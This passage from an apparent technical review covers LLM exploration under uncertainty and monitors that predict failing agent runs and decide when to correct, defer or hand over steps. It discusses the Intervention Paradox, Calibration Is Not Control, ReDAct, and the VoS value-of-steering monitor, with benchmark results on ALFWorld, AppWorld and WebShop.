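Other researchers have since tried exploration without an explicit posterior. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes one method that adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and another that asks the model for plausible descriptions of the environment and samples from them. According to the survey, exploration driven purely by language can be sensitive to temperature, especially when rewards are noisy or there are many actions. A higher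 temperature also makes choices more random however much data the model has about an action, so temperature is a poor substitute for epistemic uncertainty.

### What a bandit leaves out

In the moderation task, publishing a comment doesn't affect which comment comes next. A wrong decision loses at most 1 point and has no later effects. On a real forum, a toxic comment might drive away users, but a bandit problem doesn't include that effect.

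In a sequential task, exploring can require several actions that are useful only in combination. To find out what is behind a locked door, the gridworld agent has to fetch the key, walk to the door and open it. Suppose going to the door is the best choice under half of the plausible models, and going elsewhere is best under the other half. If the agent draws a new model at every step, it has a 1 in 32 chance of heading for the door five times in a row. The usual solution is to draw one model and use it for the whole episode.

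A mistake made while exploring can also ruin the rest of the task. Felicioni and colleagues leave text-based reinforcement learning to future work, so their results show that uncertainty can help a fine-tuned model explore when consequences are immediate, but they don't test whether it helps when consequences are delayed.

### When should a flag trigger a correction?

Whether to correct an agent depends on how often corrections repair failing runs and how often they spoil successful ones. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without help, t the flag rate among those runs and f the false-alarm rate among the successful ones. If correction repairs a share r of the flagged failing runs and spoils a share h of the flagged successful ones, the success rate changes by

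$$\Delta = p\,t\,r-(1-p)\,f\,h$$

Suppose 40 of 100 runs would fail, the flag rate is 0.75, the repair rate is 0.20, and the harm rate is 0.30. Then 30 of the 40 failing runs are flagged.

| False-alarm rate | Successful runs flagged | Runs repaired | Runs spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 | 6 | 1.8 | +4.2 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 6 | 3.6 | +2.4 |
| 0.33 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 6 | 9 | −3 |

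The flag catches the same failures in every row, but acting on it helps only if the false-alarm rate is below one third. Equivalently, the share of flags that are correct must exceed h/(r + h), which is 0.60 here. If corrections have a cost, the gain must exceed that too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.20, 42 corrections produce a net gain of 2.4 successful runs, so correcting is worthwhile only if each correction costs less than about 6% of the value of a successful run.

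### An accurate detector that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (*The Intervention Paradox*, 2026) show how large the harm can be. They trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail, and the model's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

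On HotpotQA questions, none of the three agents improved. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the type of intervention and whether the detector was calibrated. Qwen-3-8B lost 2 to 7 points and GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4. Qwen-3-8B's success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the detector at one threshold, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on course to succeed.

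Vasudev and colleagues use a simpler version of the formula, in which the repair rate r and harm rate d cover all runs, whether or not the detector flags them. Intervention then helps if the failure rate exceeds d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot in ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89.3% of the time, the repair rate was 12%, and the harm rate was 56%. The break-even failure rate was 82%, and the expected gain was 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or about 4.7 points. The best gain in the full test of 202 tasks was 2.8 points.

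The harm rate of 56% probably overstates the damage. An agent that succeeds only 11% of the time may fail on a second attempt even without interference. Some apparent repairs are also due to chance, so reruns without a correction are needed to separate the effect of the correction from that of trying again.

Better detection of failing runs would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotpotQA by 4 to 8 points. Always picking the better of two finished runs would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, although nobody can do this perfectly in practice. This fits the earlier finding that restarting a research agent when its final confidence is low works better than interrupting it midway.

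### Two runs with the same risk

Calibrating the failure estimate doesn't solve the problem, because two runs can be equally likely to fail but differ in whether help would save them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, express the value of an intervention i in situation h as

$$\tau_i(h)=Q_i(h)-Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

where each Q is the expected result, minus costs. A failure probability describes only what happens if the agent continues.

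Zhang and colleagues replayed agents to the same point and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. In ALFWorld, among situations with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. These two groups had overlapping scores, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibration can't separate them either, because it changes the scores but keeps their order. When Zhang and colleagues tested recalibration, it cut a confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the resulting decisions. Calibration still matters for a rule that compares the probability directly with a cost.

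Changing what the monitor learned to predict helped much more. With the same inputs and the same kind of model, predicting the result of an intervention instead of failure cut the average loss compared with the best choice from 0.513 to 0.094. A further test used 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when asked. The monitor trained on intervention results handed over 35% of the runs and 45% succeeded, while one based on failure risk handed over 48% and 37% succeeded. The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions.

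### Handing uncertain steps to a stronger model

Deferral can also apply to single steps. In Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues' *ReDAct* (2026), a cheaper model proposes each action. If the uncertainty of the action's tokens exceeds a threshold, a more expensive model chooses the action instead. The threshold allows about five of these deferrals per episode.

The tests used ALFWorld and a gridworld with a key and a door, much like the one in Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's experiment. In ALFWorld, deferring about 15% of steps was enough to match the expensive model's success rate. The full test cost $15.39 with Qwen3-80B deferring to Qwen3-480B, compared with $52.44 for Qwen3-480B alone. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that choosing which steps to defer by uncertainty also worked better than deferring the same number at random, which suggests that the choice of steps mattered and not only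 the extra help.

On 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as right or wrong, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 when measured on the action and 0.60 when measured on the reasoning before it. Perplexity had a slightly lower AUROC on actions (0.68) but gave the best task results.

Most deferrals in ALFWorld came late, because the cheaper model became more uncertain the further it went down a bad path. Its high uncertainty may partly reflect problems that began many steps earlier.

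### Correcting every step of 1,864 trajectories

*From Uncertainty to Action* (October 2026) directly tests whether uncertainty shows where a correction would help. The researchers ran Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B on 932 tasks each, producing 1,864 trajectories. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps.

They then returned to every step except the last, inserted a correction and let the agent finish. They did this separately with four kinds of correction:

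- Reflection: the agent's own model compares the current state with the goal.
- Critic feedback: a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and suggests a better next step.
- Stronger-model assistance: DeepSeek-V4-Flash chooses the next action.
- Memory-based guidance: an adviser diagnoses the problem with the help of notes on the agent's past failures.

This produced about 82,000 reruns, or roughly 11 correctable steps per trajectory. The resulting stepwise outcome table records how much each correction m at step t changed the final score S of trajectory τ:

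$$\Delta_m(\tau,t)=S(\tau^{m,t})-S(\tau)$$

The table includes successful trajectories, so it also shows how much harm corrections do. On AppWorld, correcting successful trajectories at a random step lowered their average score with all four mechanisms, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Qwen succeeded on 65.5% of AppWorld tasks, so with a loss of 0.32 per successful trajectory, correcting every trajectory would raise its overall average score only if it repaired more than 61% of the failing ones.

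The researchers computed 14 uncertainty measures at each step, including entropy, token probabilities and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its step was right. A combination of all 14 measures detected failing AppWorld trajectories with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

The uncertainty measures that best detected failure were not the best at locating useful corrections. The correlation between the measures' rankings on the two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. P(True) was the most consistent guide to where correction helped, although it was one of the weakest failure detectors for Gemma and did worse than chance for Qwen (AUROC 0.44). Its ranking of steps within a trajectory still correlated only weakly with the actual gains from correcting them, with a median correlation of 0.15 for memory-based guidance.

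Finding the agent's mistake doesn't show when to intervene. In trajectories that could be saved, the first step judged wrong was usually in the last third, while the best step to intervene was in the middle. The best step also depended on the correction mechanism. The four mechanisms overlapped moderately in which trajectories they could save, but hardly at all in which step was best.

### Learning where a correction helps

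The researchers used the table to train a monitor called VoS (Value of Steering). At each step, it uses the 14 measures and the step number to predict how much memory-based guidance would change the final score. Offline, it evaluates a finished trajectory without access to its score and returns to the step with the highest predicted gain, if that gain is above a threshold. Online, it intervenes at the first step where the predicted gain is above the threshold.

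The threshold depends on a harm budget, the share of successful trajectories that the monitor is allowed to interrupt. For example, with 200 successful training trajectories and a 10% budget, the threshold is set so that the monitor would interrupt 20. The researchers used training data to choose budgets between 5% and 30%. On new trajectories, the monitor may interrupt a larger share of successful ones than the budget allows.

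They compared VoS with five existing methods, three of which apply a threshold to a single signal. AUQ uses the agent's assessment of its own confidence, DS-MCM looks for unusual entropy in the reasoning, and ReDAct uses perplexity. Here are the online scores, in percent:

| Task and agent | No correction | AUQ | DS-MCM | ReDAct | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
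| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 68.2 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

Across all 12 combinations of task, agent and offline or online use, VoS improved results by an average of 7.8 points over no correction. The three threshold methods improved them by 2.0 (AUQ), 2.4 (DS-MCM) and 3.2 points (ReDAct). VoS beat the strongest of the five existing methods in 11 of the 12 combinations, and its average lead across all 12 was 2.9 points. In the remaining combination, a method that learns from entropy and the step number did better.

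The average depends heavily on Qwen in ALFWorld, where VoS gained 25.9 points offline and 18.6 online. Without those two results, the average gain is 4.9 points. Qwen also had the lowest success rate there, so it had the most failures to fix and the fewest successes that a correction could ruin. Correcting every trajectory once raised its score to 69.0%, but the same approach lowered Qwen's score on AppWorld by 9.9 points.

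Some of the gain comes from giving the agent another attempt. When the researchers returned the agent to the same step without a message, its result often changed. Subtracting that change reduced VoS's offline gain in ALFWorld from 25.9 to 17.3 points for Qwen and from 10.7 to 5.0 for Gemma. VoS was still the best method in 10 of the 12 combinations.

ReDAct did worse here than in its own tests, but this comparison allowed only one correction per trajectory, whereas the original method calls the stronger model about five times. In separate runs on AppWorld with Gemma that allowed up to five corrections, VoS still did better.

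The training target again affected the result. On AppWorld with Gemma, VoS scored 73.4% offline when trained on measured gains and 69.3% when trained to predict failure, compared with 69.0% without correction. Removing the limit on disturbing successful trajectories also reduced VoS's gain in nine of the 12 combinations.

These gains require many reruns for every new combination of benchmark, agent and correction. VoS also needs the agent's token probabilities, and stated confidence is a poor replacement. Gemma's stated confidence was 1.0 at 86% of its steps, and a monitor that used only stated confidence achieved at most about a third of VoS's gain on AppWorld.
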